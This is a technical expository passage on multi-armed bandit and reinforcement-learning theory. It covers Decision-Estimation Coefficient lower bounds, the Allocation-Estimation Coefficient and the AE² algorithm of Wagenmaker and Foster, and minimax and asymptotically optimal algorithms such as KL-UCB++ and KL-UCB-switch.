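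Wagenmaker and Foster note that the minimax regret is at most of order $\sqrt{AT}$, since the learner can ignore the extra arms and run an ordinary bandit algorithm. When $N$ is much larger than $\sqrt{AT}$, the learner cannot improve on this rate. The argument below adapts the lower-bound proof for ordinary bandits and is not a theorem from their paper.

Let $\Delta=\frac12\sqrt{A/T}$, with $T\ge A\ge2$. In a reference model $M_0$, all ordinary arms have mean $1/2$ and no extra arm is informative. This model is outside the class, and we use it only to count plays. In the model $M_{jk}$, ordinary arm $j$ has mean $1/2+\Delta$ and extra arm $k$ is informative.

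Any algorithm can be limited to $m=\sqrt{AT}$ plays of extra arms in total by making it play ordinary arm 1 for all remaining rounds once it would exceed the limit. On $M_0$, the limited algorithm plays, in expectation, some ordinary arm $j$ at most $T/A$ times and some extra arm $k$ at most $m/N$ times. The plays of arm $j$ contribute at most $(T/A)\,\Delta^2/2=1/8$ to the KL divergence between the distributions of histories under $M_0$ and $M_{jk}$. Each play of extra arm $k$ contributes at most $\log 10\approx2.3$, so if $N\ge20m$, the extra arm contributes at most 0.12.

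The total KL divergence is at most about 0.24, so by Pinsker's inequality the probability of any event changes by at most 0.35. On $M_{jk}$, the limited algorithm therefore in expectation plays arm $j$ at most $(0.5+0.35)\,T=0.85\,T$ times and spends at least $0.15\,T$ rounds on other arms.

The original algorithm may ignore the limit, which leaves two possibilities on $M_{jk}$:

- It exceeds $m$ plays of extra arms with probability at least 0.05. Each of these plays loses at least $1/2$, so its regret is at least $0.05\times m/2=\sqrt{AT}/40$.
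- It exceeds $m$ with a smaller probability. It then behaves like the limited algorithm in more than 95 per cent of runs and still spends at least $0.10\,T$ rounds in expectation away from arm $j$. Its regret is at least $0.10\,T\Delta=\sqrt{AT}/20$.

Every algorithm therefore has regret of at least $\sqrt{AT}/40$ on some model in the class when $N\ge20\sqrt{AT}$. With ten ordinary arms, a million rounds and 65,000 extra arms, this lower bound is 79 even without optimized constants, while the Graves-Lai expression is at most 7.7. The ratio of the lower bound to the Graves-Lai expression grows like $\sqrt T/\log T$ if $N$ grows along with $\sqrt T$.

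For smaller $N$, the same argument with $m=N/20$ gives a regret of at least order $N$. This regret comes from searching for the informative arm, and the search is worthwhile only while $N$ is below roughly $\sqrt{AT}$. If $N$ stays fixed and $T$ goes to infinity, the regret from searching becomes negligible relative to $\log T$, and the Graves-Lai coefficient is correct again.

The DEC can account for the regret incurred during the search, but only with a suitable nominal model. Suppose the nominal model belongs to the class and so has an informative arm. The learner can check this guess by playing that arm with probability $3.3/\gamma$, because every model with a different best arm would produce clearly different data there. The value of the game is then at most $3.3/\gamma$ for any $A$ and $N$, which corresponds to a regret of order $\sqrt T$ instead of $\sqrt{AT}$. The learner has no such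 guess to check until it has found the informative arm.

The average of all models $M_{jk}$ better describes what the learner knows. In this average, every extra arm displays a uniformly random number, and the ordinary arms are tied. If the learner plays extra arms with total probability $s$, it loses at least $s/2$ and gains at most $2s/N$ of information for distinguishing the average from a typical $M_{jk}$. For $N\ge4\gamma$, this information is not worth the loss, so the learner does best to ignore the extra arms. The value of the game is then at least $(A-1)/(2\gamma)$ when nature uses a gap of $A/\gamma$. With $\gamma$ near $\sqrt{AT}$, this gives the correct rate.

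E2D's estimates are often averages of this kind, and its guarantee covers them. The original lower bound for the DEC requires the nominal model to belong to the class, but *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) extends it to averages, for a variant of the DEC that also includes regret under the nominal model.

### The lower-bound proof

The tests so far concern particular classes. Foster and colleagues also prove that the DEC gives a lower bound on regret in every class. Their proof follows the outline of the $\sqrt{AT}$ argument, but the hard model comes from nature's move in the DEC game instead of a hand-picked family.

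Fix an algorithm and a nominal model $\bar M$ in the class. Run the algorithm on $\bar M$, and let $\bar p$ be the average of its decision probabilities over the $T$ rounds. Since $\bar p$ is one of the distributions that the learner could choose in the DEC game, nature has a reply $M$ with

$$\sum_\pi\bar p_\pi\,\Delta^M(\pi)\ \ge\ \mathsf{dec}_\gamma+\gamma I,\qquad I=\sum_\pi\bar p_\pi\,D_{\mathrm H}^2\big(M(\pi),\bar M(\pi)\big).$$

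The left-hand side is the regret under $M$ of the decisions the algorithm makes when $\bar M$ is true. The algorithm does not incur this regret, because if $M$ were true, it would see different data and might make different decisions.

The change of measure deals with this. Let $q$ be the average of the algorithm's decision probabilities when it runs on $M$. The quantity to bound from below is the sum of two actual regrets per round, that of $q$ under $M$ and that of $\bar p$ under $\bar M$. Call it $S$. Let $X$ be the sum with the models exchanged, so that it contains the regret of $\bar p$ under $M$ and of $q$ under $\bar M$. Nature's reply guarantees that $X\ge\mathsf{dec}_\gamma+\gamma I$. The difference between the two sums is

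$$S-X=\sum_\pi(q_\pi-\bar p_\pi)\big(\Delta^M(\pi)-\Delta^{\bar M}(\pi)\big).$$

This difference is small if the gaps of the two models are similar and the algorithm behaves similarly on both. Suppose nature may use only models whose gaps differ from those of $\bar M$ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every decision. A relative of Pinsker's inequality then gives

$$|S-X|\ \le\ 4\varepsilon D^2+\tfrac12(S+X),$$

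where $D^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of the whole history under $M$ and $\bar M$. It is at most $cTI$, where $c$ is a constant times a logarithmic factor. Rearranging gives

$$S\ \ge\ \frac X3-\frac83\,\varepsilon cTI\ \ge\ \frac{\mathsf{dec}_\gamma}{3}+\Big(\frac\gamma3-\frac83\,\varepsilon cT\Big)I.$$

With $\varepsilon=\gamma/(8cT)$, the last bracket is zero and $S$ is at least a third of the DEC. The algorithm therefore has regret of at least $\mathsf{dec}_\gamma T/6$ on at least one of $M$ and $\bar M$. Both belong to the class, so its worst-case regret is at least this large.

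The more informative the algorithm's decisions are, the more its behaviour on $M$ can differ from its behaviour on $\bar M$, and the DEC's penalty term $\gamma I$ compensates exactly for that difference. The regret must be measured under nature's model $M$. If the first inequality concerned the regret of $\bar p$ under $\bar M$, an algorithm that plays well on the nominal model could make the left-hand side zero, and the proof would have no regret to transfer to another model.

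### Why the alternatives must be close

The proof allows nature only alternatives within a radius $\varepsilon$ of about $\gamma/T$, a restriction Foster and colleagues call *localisation*. A worked example shows that the bound would be false without it.

Suppose arm 1 always has mean $1/2$. In the nominal model all other arms have mean $1/4$, and in each of the $A-1$ alternatives one of them has mean $3/4$ instead. With the nominal model as reference, the full DEC is at least $(A-1)/(4A+\gamma)$, which is of order $A/\gamma$ for large $\gamma$. A learner can play each arm of order $\log T$ times, check whether any arm has mean $3/4$, and then stay with the best one, so its regret is only of order $A\log T$. The DEC value is therefore not admissible at $\gamma=\sqrt{AT}$, because it would imply that every algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{AT}$ on some model.

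Localisation removes the contradiction. Every alternative changes the gaps by $1/4$, so nature can use one only if $\gamma/T$ is of constant order. The DEC is then of order $A/T$, so the lower bound is of order $A$, up to logarithms. In the ordinary bandit class, nature can choose smaller gaps. Its best choice, a gap of about $A/\gamma$, lies within the localisation radius once $\gamma$ is of order $\sqrt{AT}$, which gives a lower bound of order $\sqrt{AT}$.

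Foster and colleagues also prove a version with weaker localisation, which requires only that the best mean under $M$ exceed the best mean under $\bar M$ by no more than $\varepsilon$. This version bounds regret with a certain probability instead of in expectation. If the algorithm's regret often exceeds order $\gamma$ on either model, the result already holds. Otherwise, the proof can ignore most runs with large regret and use localisation to control the rest. Without localisation, decisions on those remaining runs that were nearly optimal under $\bar M$ could be much worse under $M$ if $M$ had a far higher reward elsewhere.

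In most standard problems, the restriction changes the rate by no more than logarithmic factors, but it severely worsens the constants. In the version for expected regret, $8c$ is at least 2,048. The DEC of the localised class is at most $\varepsilon$, because the learner can always make the nominal best decision, and it is also at most of order $A/\gamma$. For 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, the theorem therefore gives a lower bound on regret of only about 1, whereas the older bound $\sqrt{AT}/20$ gives about 16.

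### What a worst-case measure gives up

These proofs work because nature may pick any model in the class. *Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (2024) criticises the DEC for this feature and calls the DEC an inherently worst-case measure, because nature's model may be much harder than the true one.

A learner that keeps $\gamma$ at its minimax value does not benefit from an easy environment. Inverse gap weighting, a rule that attains the order $A/\gamma$ for ordinary bandits, is an example. It plays each inferior arm with a probability roughly inversely proportional to $\gamma$ times the arm's estimated gap. An arm with a larger gap gets fewer plays but loses more on each, so each inferior arm adds about $1/\gamma$ to the regret per round whatever its gap. With ten arms, a million rounds and $\gamma=\sqrt{AT}\approx3{,}162$, the nine inferior arms add about 2,850 in total, ignoring constants,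 whether the gaps are 0.1 or 0.5. The Graves-Lai expression falls from 2,487 at a gap of 0.1 to 497 at 0.5.

### How much of this is proved

The theorems show that the localised DEC is a lower bound on worst-case regret in every class and that E2D comes close to it. Foster and Rakhlin call the upper bounds optimal "up to the cost of estimation". Estimation can matter, as in $d$-dimensional linear bandits, where the DEC lower bound is $\sqrt{dT}$ but the optimal regret is of order $d\sqrt T$. The examples above also show that the Graves-Lai coefficient does not determine minimax regret, with or without a cap.

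A stronger claim is that the choice of model for counting regret is the reason. Foster and colleagues write only that they "believe" this difference is "a fundamental consequence" of studying minimax regret with finite samples instead of asymptotic instance-dependent regret. In support, they point out that all finite-sample guarantees then available for the Graves-Lai coefficient rely on strong assumptions, such as a finite set of decisions. These assumptions control the error from solving the program for an estimated model instead of the true one.

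This is evidence about the proofs known by then and does not rule out better ones. The two games also differ in more than whose regret they count, so if the Graves-Lai coefficient fails, we cannot tell which difference caused it. In the informative-arm class, the DEC gives too low a rate if the nominal model has to belong to the class. The theorems also leave open whether some other measure could count only nominal regret and still give the minimax rate, perhaps with a different rule for how much evidence the learner needs.

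A worst-case guarantee must bound regret when the learner does not know the true model, and both the analysis of E2D and the lower-bound proof use the fact that nature's model could be the true one. The Graves-Lai program instead gives the lowest-regret allocation that meets its information constraints for a learner that already knows the model, and leaves out the difficulty of finding that allocation. Wagenmaker and Foster's measure of that difficulty, the Allocation-Estimation Coefficient (AEC), is of order $N$ in the informative-arm class when $N$ is large.

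## The cost of learning an instance-optimal allocation

The Graves-Lai program's allocation depends on the true model. In the treatment example with pure A, pure B and a mixture, the doctor should give pure B to about $8\log T$ patients if B has no effect, but to about $32\log T$ if B is a quarter as effective as A. The doctor has to try B before knowing which number is right.

An instance-optimal algorithm incurs regret both from finding the optimal allocation and from following it. The asymptotic limit includes only the regret from following it, because the regret from finding it grows more slowly than $\log T$. Wagenmaker and Foster point out that essentially all existing algorithms that reach the limit, including OSSB, estimate an allocation and then follow the estimate. At a finite horizon, the regret from estimation can be much larger than the regret from following the allocation.

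### When every policy is a separate decision

For general model classes, the best earlier bound that Wagenmaker and Foster cite is one that Dong and Ma proved in 2022. In their summary it has the form

$$\mathrm{Reg}_M(T)\ \le\ \mathsf{glc}(\mathcal M,M)\,\log T+\mathrm{poly}\Big(|\Pi|,\frac1{\Delta_{\min}}\Big)\,(\log T)^{1-c},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of decisions, $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap between the best decision and any other under $M$, and $c>0$ is a constant. The second term reflects the simplest way to learn an allocation, which is to make every decision a number of times, estimate the model from the data and solve the program for the estimate.

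This is reasonable for ten arms but not for reinforcement learning, where a decision is a whole policy. A policy chooses one of $A$ actions in each of $S$ states at each of $H$ steps, so there are $A^{HS}$ policies. The Graves-Lai coefficient is typically only polynomial in $S$, $A$ and $H$. For the Graves-Lai term to dominate the regret, $(\log T)^c$ must exceed a polynomial in $A^{HS}$, so $T$ must be doubly exponential in $S$.

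The table shows how fast this grows with two actions and four steps. Its assumptions favour the bound. The second term is exactly $|\Pi|$, independent of $T$, and the Graves-Lai coefficient is 100 in every row.

| States | Policies | Rounds until the leading term is the larger one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,096 | about $6\times10^{17}$ |
| 4 | 65,536 | about $10^{285}$ |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | about $10^{4554}$ |

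Each additional state multiplies the number of policies by 16, which raises the required number of rounds to the 16th power.

The problem with five states looks easier than this. It has only 40 combinations of state, action and step, and the value of every policy depends on the rewards and transitions at these 40. A learner can therefore learn a lot about other policies by running one, and has no reason to try a million policies one by one. Linear bandits have the same property, since the mean rewards of $d$ well-chosen arms determine those of all the others. Algorithms for linear bandits that predate Wagenmaker and Foster's already replace $|\Pi|$ in the second term with the dimension $d$, but their techniques do not carry over to other classes.

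### Arms that spell out the answer

*Crush Optimism with Pessimism* (Jun and Zhang, 2020) studies a class of bandits in which trying every arm is obviously wasteful. Foster and Rakhlin describe a version with $A$ ordinary arms and $\log_2 A$ "cheating" arms, whose mean rewards encode the index of the best ordinary arm in binary, so ten cheating arms are enough for 1,024 ordinary arms. The cheating arms have low rewards in every model of the class, so none of them is ever the best arm.

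The smallest example from Jun and Zhang has two ordinary arms and one cheating arm, with means $1$, $1-\varepsilon$ and $0$. The only competing model has means $1$, $1+\varepsilon$ and $\Lambda$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\Lambda=1/2$ and noise of variance 1, each play of the second arm adds 0.01 to the regret and yields $0.02^2/2=0.0002$ of evidence against the competing model, so ruling that model out with the second arm adds $50\log T$ to the regret. Each play of the cheating arm adds 1 to the regret but yields 0.125 of evidence, so ruling the model out with that arm adds only $8\log T$. Jun and Zhang prove that the optimal allocation for this class explores only with the cheating arms.

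With 1,024 ordinary arms and the same $\Lambda$, about 516 plays of each cheating arm are enough to read all ten digits with an error probability of at most one in a million. The regret over a million rounds is then at most about 5,200, however close the ordinary arms are to one another. Without the cheating arms, the minimax rate is $\sqrt{AT}=32{,}000$. In general, Foster and Rakhlin show that the cheating arms reduce the dependence of the regret on $A$ from linear to logarithmic. UCB and Thompson sampling never play them, just as they neglect pure B in the treatment example.

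An algorithm that learns the allocation by sampling every arm would also lose most of this advantage at a finite horizon, because it would spend rounds on all 1,024 ordinary arms. Jun and Zhang's algorithm has a finite-time bound whose lower-order terms depend on the number of "effective arms" instead of the number of all arms. Wagenmaker and Foster note that the effective number can be much smaller, but that nobody knows whether it is small in standard classes such as linear bandits.

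The cheating-code class is also unusually easy because the learner knows in advance which arms are informative. In the class of bandits where only one of $N$ extra arms is informative, the learner first has to find that arm.

### The Allocation-Estimation Coefficient

Wagenmaker and Foster define the AEC for an arbitrary class. They describe an allocation by its proportions $\lambda$, which add up to 1, and call $\lambda$ $\varepsilon$-optimal for a model $M$ if some number $n$ satisfies

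$$\sum_\pi\lambda_\pi\,\Delta^M(\pi)\le\frac{(1+\varepsilon)\,\mathsf{glc}(\mathcal M,M)}{n}\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_\pi\lambda_\pi\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M(\pi)\,\|\,M'(\pi))\ge\frac{1-\varepsilon}{n}\ \text{ for all } M'\in\mathcal M^{\mathrm{alt}}(M).$$

In other words, $n\log T$ rounds of $\lambda$ gather nearly enough evidence against every alternative, with regret at most a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ above the minimum. For a nominal model $\bar M$, the AEC is

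$$\mathsf{aec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal M,\bar M)=\inf_{\lambda,\,\omega}\ \sup_{\substack{M\in\mathcal M:\ \lambda\text{ is not}\\ \varepsilon\text{-optimal for }M}}\ \frac{1}{\sum_\pi\omega_\pi\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar M(\pi)\,\|\,M(\pi))}.$$

The learner proposes an allocation $\lambda$ and an exploration distribution $\omega$. Nature then picks a model for which $\lambda$ is the wrong allocation and which is hard to distinguish from the learner's guess $\bar M$ by sampling from $\omega$. The value is the number of rounds of sampling from $\omega$ needed to gather one unit of evidence against nature's model. The AEC of the class is the largest value over all choices of $\bar M$, including averages of models in the class.

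If $\bar M$ belongs to the class, the learner has to propose an allocation that suits $\bar M$. Otherwise nature would pick $\bar M$ itself, no data could distinguish it from the guess, and the value would be infinite. Nature instead picks a model that needs a different allocation, even if that model has the same best decision as $\bar M$. In the Graves-Lai program, nature may pick only models with a different best decision, because the learner's allocation is already correct.

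Models with the same best arm matter because their optimal allocations can differ. Consider a bandit with ten Gaussian arms, nine of them 0.1 below the best. The optimal number of plays of an inferior arm is proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, so with an error tolerance of $\varepsilon=0.1$, the learner's allocation becomes wrong once an arm's true gap is more than roughly 10 per cent smaller than estimated. Detecting a change of 0.01 in a mean takes about 20,000 plays for each unit of evidence, or 180,000 rounds for all nine arms. This agrees with Wagenmaker and Foster's lower bound on the AEC for such bandits, which is of order $A/(\varepsilon^2\Delta^2)$. The optimal allocation gives each inferior arm only about 2,800 plays in a million rounds, so an algorithm close to the asymptotic optimum would still have only a rough estimate of the optimal allocation by then.

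The DEC and the AEC both evaluate the learner's proposal under the worst-case model. In the DEC, the proposal is the learner's decisions in the current round, and in the AEC it is the learner's plan for confirming the best decision. Wagenmaker and Foster state that the AEC always yields a bound on the DEC, but not the other way round.

### The AE² algorithm

Their algorithm AE² (Allocation Estimation via Adaptive Exploration) solves the AEC game during the run, much as E2D solves the DEC game. In round $t$ it does the following:

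1. It takes the best decision under its current estimate and tests whether the exploration data so far rule out every model in which that decision is not optimal. The data must favour the estimates over each such model by at least $\log(t\log t)$ in log-likelihood.
2. If the test succeeds, AE² makes that decision.
3. If the test fails, AE² solves the AEC game with its estimate as the nominal model. It draws a decision from $\lambda$ with a probability close to 1, and otherwise from $\omega$, and then updates its estimate with the result.

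The threshold keeps the probability of exploiting a wrong decision in round $t$ at about $1/(t\log t)$. Over all rounds, these probabilities sum to only about $\log\log T$, and the regret from exploitation is also about $\log\log T$.

The regret from exploration depends on whether $\lambda$ suits the true model. If it does not, the true model is among those covered by the AEC's worst case, so each round has a fair chance of yielding evidence that the estimate is wrong. The total error of a good estimation method grows only like a power of the logarithm of the number of exploration rounds. The number of exploration rounds with a bad $\lambda$ is therefore at most about the AEC times this error.

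If $\lambda$ suits the true model and the estimate has the same best decision as that model, each unit of evidence adds at most $(1+\varepsilon)\,\mathsf{glc}$ to the regret, and the test ends the exploration after about $\log T$ units. If the estimate has a different best decision, following $\lambda$ also produces evidence against the estimate, so the limit on the estimation error applies and such rounds are rare.

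Adding these parts, Wagenmaker and Foster prove that on every model $M$ in a suitable class

$$\mathrm{Reg}_M(T)\le(1+\varepsilon)\,\mathsf{glc}(\mathcal M,M)\log T+C_1\,\mathsf{aec}_{\varepsilon/12}(\mathcal M)\,(\log\log T)^{3/2}+C_2\sqrt{\log T}.$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ depend polynomially on $1/\varepsilon$, on the inverse of the smallest gap of any model in the class, and on how regular the class is. $C_2$ also contains the square root of the AEC and powers of $\log\log T$. Neither constant depends explicitly on the number of decisions. The AEC is at most roughly polynomial in that number and can be far smaller. Nobody knows the best possible order in $T$ for the additional terms, but Jun and Zhang showed that in some classes a term of order $\log\log T$ is unavoidable.

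AE² requires solving a min-max problem over the whole class in every exploration round, and Wagenmaker and Foster see little hope of doing this efficiently in general. Their results concern how much data a learner needs, not how much computation.

### Why the burn-in is exponential in the AEC

In the upper bound, the Graves-Lai term becomes the largest once $\log T$ exceeds the AEC, up to the hidden factors. Wagenmaker and Foster prove a matching lower bound for algorithms with two properties. On every model, the regret must be at most $2\,\mathsf{glc}\log T$, and the algorithm must output an $\varepsilon$-optimal allocation with high probability. No such algorithm exists unless

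$$\log T\ \ge\ \kappa\cdot\sup_{\bar M}\ \mathsf{aec}_\varepsilon(\bar M),$$

where $\kappa$ stands for factors such as the smallest gap, and nature may pick only models that share a best decision with $\bar M$ and produce the same data there.

The logarithm comes from the limit on regret. Without that limit, a learner could explore in every round, and $T$ would only need to be about as large as the AEC. A learner with regret of at most $2\,\mathsf{glc}\log T$ can make inferior decisions only about $(2\,\mathsf{glc}/\Delta_{\min})\log T$ times. It can play the best decision any number of times, but doing so gives no information about the models to which nature is restricted.

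This lower bound is trivial for ordinary bandits because their Graves-Lai coefficient is of order $A/\Delta$. The allocation therefore already includes enough plays of every arm, and the factor $A$ cancels on both sides.

The informative-arm class is the opposite case. Suppose there are ten ordinary arms and $N=1{,}000$ extra arms, and the learner guesses that ordinary arm 1 is best and that every extra arm displays almost random numbers. An allocation $\lambda$ can suit only one position of the informative arm, because dividing its plays between two extra arms would double the regret. Nature can therefore put the informative arm in whichever of the other 999 positions $\omega$ plays least. Each play of that arm gives about 1.85 of evidence against the guess, so the value of the game is at least about $N/1.85=540$. Wagenmaker and Foster prove that the AEC is of order $N$ when $N$ is large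 compared with $A/\Delta^2$.

The lower bound then requires $\log T$ to be of order $N$. If the hidden factors were 1, a learner would need $T=e^{1000}$ rounds, or about $10^{434}$, before it could be close to instance-optimal and also know its allocation.

The hidden factors multiply the exponent, so they greatly affect the required horizon. Wagenmaker and Foster prove a version in which $\log T$ must exceed a constant times $\beta^2\varepsilon^2N$, where $\beta$ is the probability that the informative arm displays the best arm by design rather than by chance. With $\beta$ near $1/2$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $N=1{,}000$, $\beta^2\varepsilon^2N$ is only about 2.5, so any practical horizon would satisfy the condition. They call the dependence on these parameters "certainly loose".

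A direct count supports the larger figure. In this example with $\beta=0.9$, the optimal allocation plays the informative arm about $0.56\log T$ times. A learner that stays within twice the Graves-Lai expression can therefore play the extra arms at most about $1.1\log T$ times in total, or 15 times in a million rounds. Trying each of the 1,000 extra arms once requires $\log T\approx 900$, or about $10^{391}$ rounds.

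This limit is not worth keeping over a million rounds, because trying every extra arm once adds at most 1,000 to the regret. That is less than the ordinary minimax rate of $\sqrt{AT}\approx3{,}162$, though about 130 times the Graves-Lai expression of 7.7.

Neither of the earlier measures reflects how long the search takes, because the Graves-Lai coefficient is at most 0.56 and the minimax regret is at most of order $\sqrt{AT}$ for every $N$. With ten million extra arms and a million rounds, the minimax regret would be no larger, but the learner could not try each extra arm even once. The DEC measures minimax regret, so it does not reflect the search time either.

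### Linear bandits and reinforcement learning

The basic version of AE² requires a lower limit on the gaps of all models in the class. The class of all bandits with means between 0 and 1 has no such limit. A second version, AE²⋆, removes the requirement by letting nature pick only models with sufficiently large gaps and gradually relaxing this restriction. Until the true model falls within it, exploration comes with no useful guarantee. The regret is at most

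$$(1+\varepsilon)\,\mathsf{glc}\log T+C_1'\,\mathsf{aec}_\star^3\,(\log\log T)^{3/2}+C_2'(\log T)^{6/7},$$

where $\mathsf{aec}_\star$ is the AEC with nature restricted to models about as well-behaved as the true one, and the constants depend on the true model's smallest gap $\Delta_{\min}$. AE²⋆ does not need to know that gap.

To bound the AEC, Wagenmaker and Foster look for a single mixture of decisions such that any two models that fit its data must nearly agree everywhere. For linear bandits, a mixture over about $d$ directions is enough. For reinforcement learning with finitely many states, a mixture of policies that reaches every state and action is enough, regardless of the number of policies. The table gives the resulting bounds, omitting constants and minor logarithms. It uses $B=1/\Delta_{\min}+n_\star$, where $n_\star$ is the number of plays of the best decision, in units of $\log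 T$, after which further plays add no useful evidence.

| Class | Number of decisions | Upper bound on the AEC |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-armed bandit | $A$ | $A^{15}/(\varepsilon^{8}\Delta_{\min}^{24})$ |
| Linear bandit in $d$ dimensions | Any | $d^3B^8/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Contextual bandit | $A$ to the power of the number of contexts | $A^3B^8/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Reinforcement learning | $A^{HS}$ | $S^5A^5H^{14}B^{24}\log^4(1/P_{\min})/\varepsilon^4$ |

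In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information, such as a patient's record, before each choice among $A$ actions. The bound does not depend on the number of possible records. In the last row, $P_{\min}$ is the smallest probability of any transition between states.

These were the first instance-optimal guarantees for reinforcement learning with finitely many states whose lower-order terms are polynomial in $S$, $A$ and $H$. The improvement over Dong and Ma is exponential in $S$, but the polynomials are very large. For ten arms with $\Delta_{\min}=\varepsilon=0.1$, the first row gives $10^{47}$, compared with about 180,000 in the rough calculation above. AE²⋆'s bound contains the cube of the first-row expression. Wagenmaker and Foster derived these polynomials with general tools and expect a specialised analysis to improve them.

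For reinforcement learning with five states, two actions and four steps, the last row exceeds $10^{41}$ even without $n_\star$ and $P_{\min}$, although there are only about a million policies. In a problem this small, Dong and Ma's bound may well be smaller. The last term of the regret bound also shrinks very slowly relative to $\log T$, since $(\log T)^{6/7}$ falls to a tenth of $\log T$ only when $\log T$ reaches ten million.

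The guarantees also rest on several conditions:

- The true model has a unique best decision and a positive Graves-Lai coefficient.
- Small changes in a model change the KL divergences only a little, and log-likelihood ratios rarely take extreme values.
- A moderate number of models approximates the whole class.
- Further plays of the best decision stop being useful at some point, so that $n_\star$ is finite. The Graves-Lai program allows any number of such plays, but a learner with finitely many rounds cannot make arbitrarily many. For reinforcement learning, Wagenmaker and Foster bound $n_\star$ when the mean reward at each step is below $1/H^2$.

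For reinforcement learning, they also assume that every transition between states has a probability of at least $P_{\min}>0$. This excludes many ordinary problems, such as a board game in which most moves are impossible from a given position. The bound depends on $P_{\min}$ only through $\log(1/P_{\min})$, so the assumed value can be tiny. Dong and Ma do not need the assumption, but their second term grows polynomially with one over the probability of the rarest possible run. If that run contains ten transitions of probability 0.01 each, one over its probability is $10^{20}$, while $\log(1/0.01)$ is 4.6.

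### Low regret without a known allocation

The lower bound on $\log T$ applies to algorithms that learn an $\varepsilon$-optimal allocation, and an algorithm might have low regret without learning one. If an algorithm's expected regret is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the Graves-Lai expression on every model and $T$ is large enough, its expected numbers of plays form a near-optimal allocation. But on a single run, the numbers of plays might be far from their expected values with substantial probability, and then observing that run would not reveal the allocation. Wagenmaker and Foster cannot rule out such algorithms.

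The lower bound extends to regret itself under an additional condition on the *second moment*, the average of the squared regret. Its square root must be at most $2\,\mathsf{glc}\log T$ on every model, which excludes algorithms whose regret is usually small but occasionally very large. The proof uses repeated runs of an algorithm that meets the condition to estimate its average numbers of plays reliably, then applies the earlier lower bound to the estimate.

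The resulting requirement is much weaker because it bounds $(\log T)^3$ from below instead of $\log T$. If the AEC is 1,000 and the hidden factors are 1, $\log T$ has to be at least 10, so the requirement is met after about 22,000 rounds instead of $e^{1000}$.

A rough calculation suggests that the condition is also severe. An algorithm whose regret is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the Graves-Lai expression gathers only about $(1+\varepsilon)\log T$ units of evidence against the hardest alternative. If that alternative is the true model, the algorithm misses the best decision with probability roughly $T^{-(1+\varepsilon)}$, and its regret is then proportional to $T$. These rare runs add a term of order $T^{1-\varepsilon}$ to the average squared regret, which far exceeds any constant multiple of $(\log T)^2$ when $T$ is large. The theorem may therefore apply to few near-optimal algorithms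 at long horizons. Wagenmaker and Foster leave open whether an algorithm that is optimal only in expected regret must also go through a burn-in set by the AEC.

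## Algorithms and bounds that combine the two standards

In the multi-armed bandit, a single algorithm can meet both standards. This is difficult because the hardest model changes with $T$, while the Lai-Robbins bound concerns a fixed model. KL-UCB asymptotically matches the Lai-Robbins bound, but its worst-case regret exceeds the minimax rate. MOSS attains the minimax rate, but its guarantee on fixed models is poor.

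### KL-UCB++ and KL-UCB-switch

Ménard and Garivier (2017), in *A minimax and asymptotically optimal algorithm for stochastic bandits*, gave the first proof that one algorithm can do both with any number of arms. Their algorithm, KL-UCB++, is for families of reward distributions in which the mean determines everything else, such as rewards of 0 or 1, or Gaussian rewards with known variance. Let $\mathrm{kl}(p,q)$ be the KL divergence between the members of the family with means $p$ and $q$. After $n$ plays of an arm with average reward $\hat p$, the arm's index is the largest mean $q$ that satisfies

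$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat p,q)\le\frac{g(n)}{n},\qquad g(n)=\log_+\!\Big(\frac{T}{An}\Big(1+\log_+^2\frac{T}{An}\Big)\Big),$$

where $\log_+$ is the logarithm with negative values replaced by zero. The algorithm plays the arm with the highest index. For Gaussian rewards with variance 1, the index is the average plus a bonus of $\sqrt{2g(n)/n}$.

When $T$ is very large and an arm has had only about $\log T$ plays, $g(n)$ is close to $\log T$, the amount of evidence the Lai-Robbins bound requires. Once an arm has had $T/A$ plays, $g(n)$ is zero, as in MOSS. The table shows how many plays the bonus takes to shrink to the size of the gap, for ten Gaussian arms and a million rounds.

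| Gap | Plays until the bonus equals the gap | Lai-Robbins number, $2\log T/\Delta^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88 | 111 |
| 0.1 | 1,440 | 2,760 |
| 0.01 | 35,400 | 276,000 |

At the smallest gap, exploring all nine inferior arms at the Lai-Robbins rate would take 2.5 million rounds, more than the learner has. Ménard and Garivier explain that removing the bonus after about $T/A$ plays hardly matters when the best arm is much better than the others, but is essential when the gaps are of order $\sqrt{A/T}$.

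The proof of the worst-case bound splits each round's regret into two parts. Since the algorithm plays the arm with the highest index, the regret is at most the amount by which the best arm's index falls below its mean, plus the amount by which the played arm's index exceeds its own mean. Each part averages at most order $\sqrt{A/T}$ per round. For rewards between 0 and 1, total regret is therefore at most $38\sqrt{AT}+A$.

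For a fixed model, the bound on the expected plays of an inferior arm $j$ contains a margin $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}[N_j]\le\frac{\log T}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_j+\delta,\ \mu^\star-\delta)}+O\Big(\frac{\log\log T}{\delta^2}\Big),$$

where $\mu_j$ is the arm's mean and $\mu^\star$ the best mean. Letting $\delta$ shrink slowly as $T$ grows gives the Lai-Robbins constant. At a finite horizon, $\delta$ has to be at least $\sqrt{22VA/T}$, where $V$ is the largest variance in the family, and at most a third of the gap. For ten Gaussian arms with variance 1 and gaps of 0.1, no $\delta$ meets both conditions until $T$ is about 198,000. At that point the leading term is still nine times the Lai-Robbins number, because the margins have reduced the distance between the two means to a third.

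When rewards can have any distribution on $[0,1]$, the mean no longer determines the distribution, and KL-UCB++ loses its asymptotic optimality but keeps its worst-case bound. *KL-UCB-switch* closes this gap. For the first $(T/A)^{1/5}$ plays of an arm, its algorithm uses a KL-UCB index that takes account of the whole distribution of the observed rewards, and then it changes to the MOSS index. The regret is at most $(A-1)+23\sqrt{AT}$ in the worst case. On a fixed model with a best mean strictly between 0 and 1, the expected number of plays of an inferior arm is at most

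$$\frac{\log T-\log\log T}{D_j}+O(1),$$

where $D_j$ is the smallest divergence by which arm $j$ could become the best arm. The negative $\log\log T$ term matches the order of the correction in the lower bound of Garivier and colleagues, and it is one reason why simulated regret often lies below the Lai-Robbins limit.

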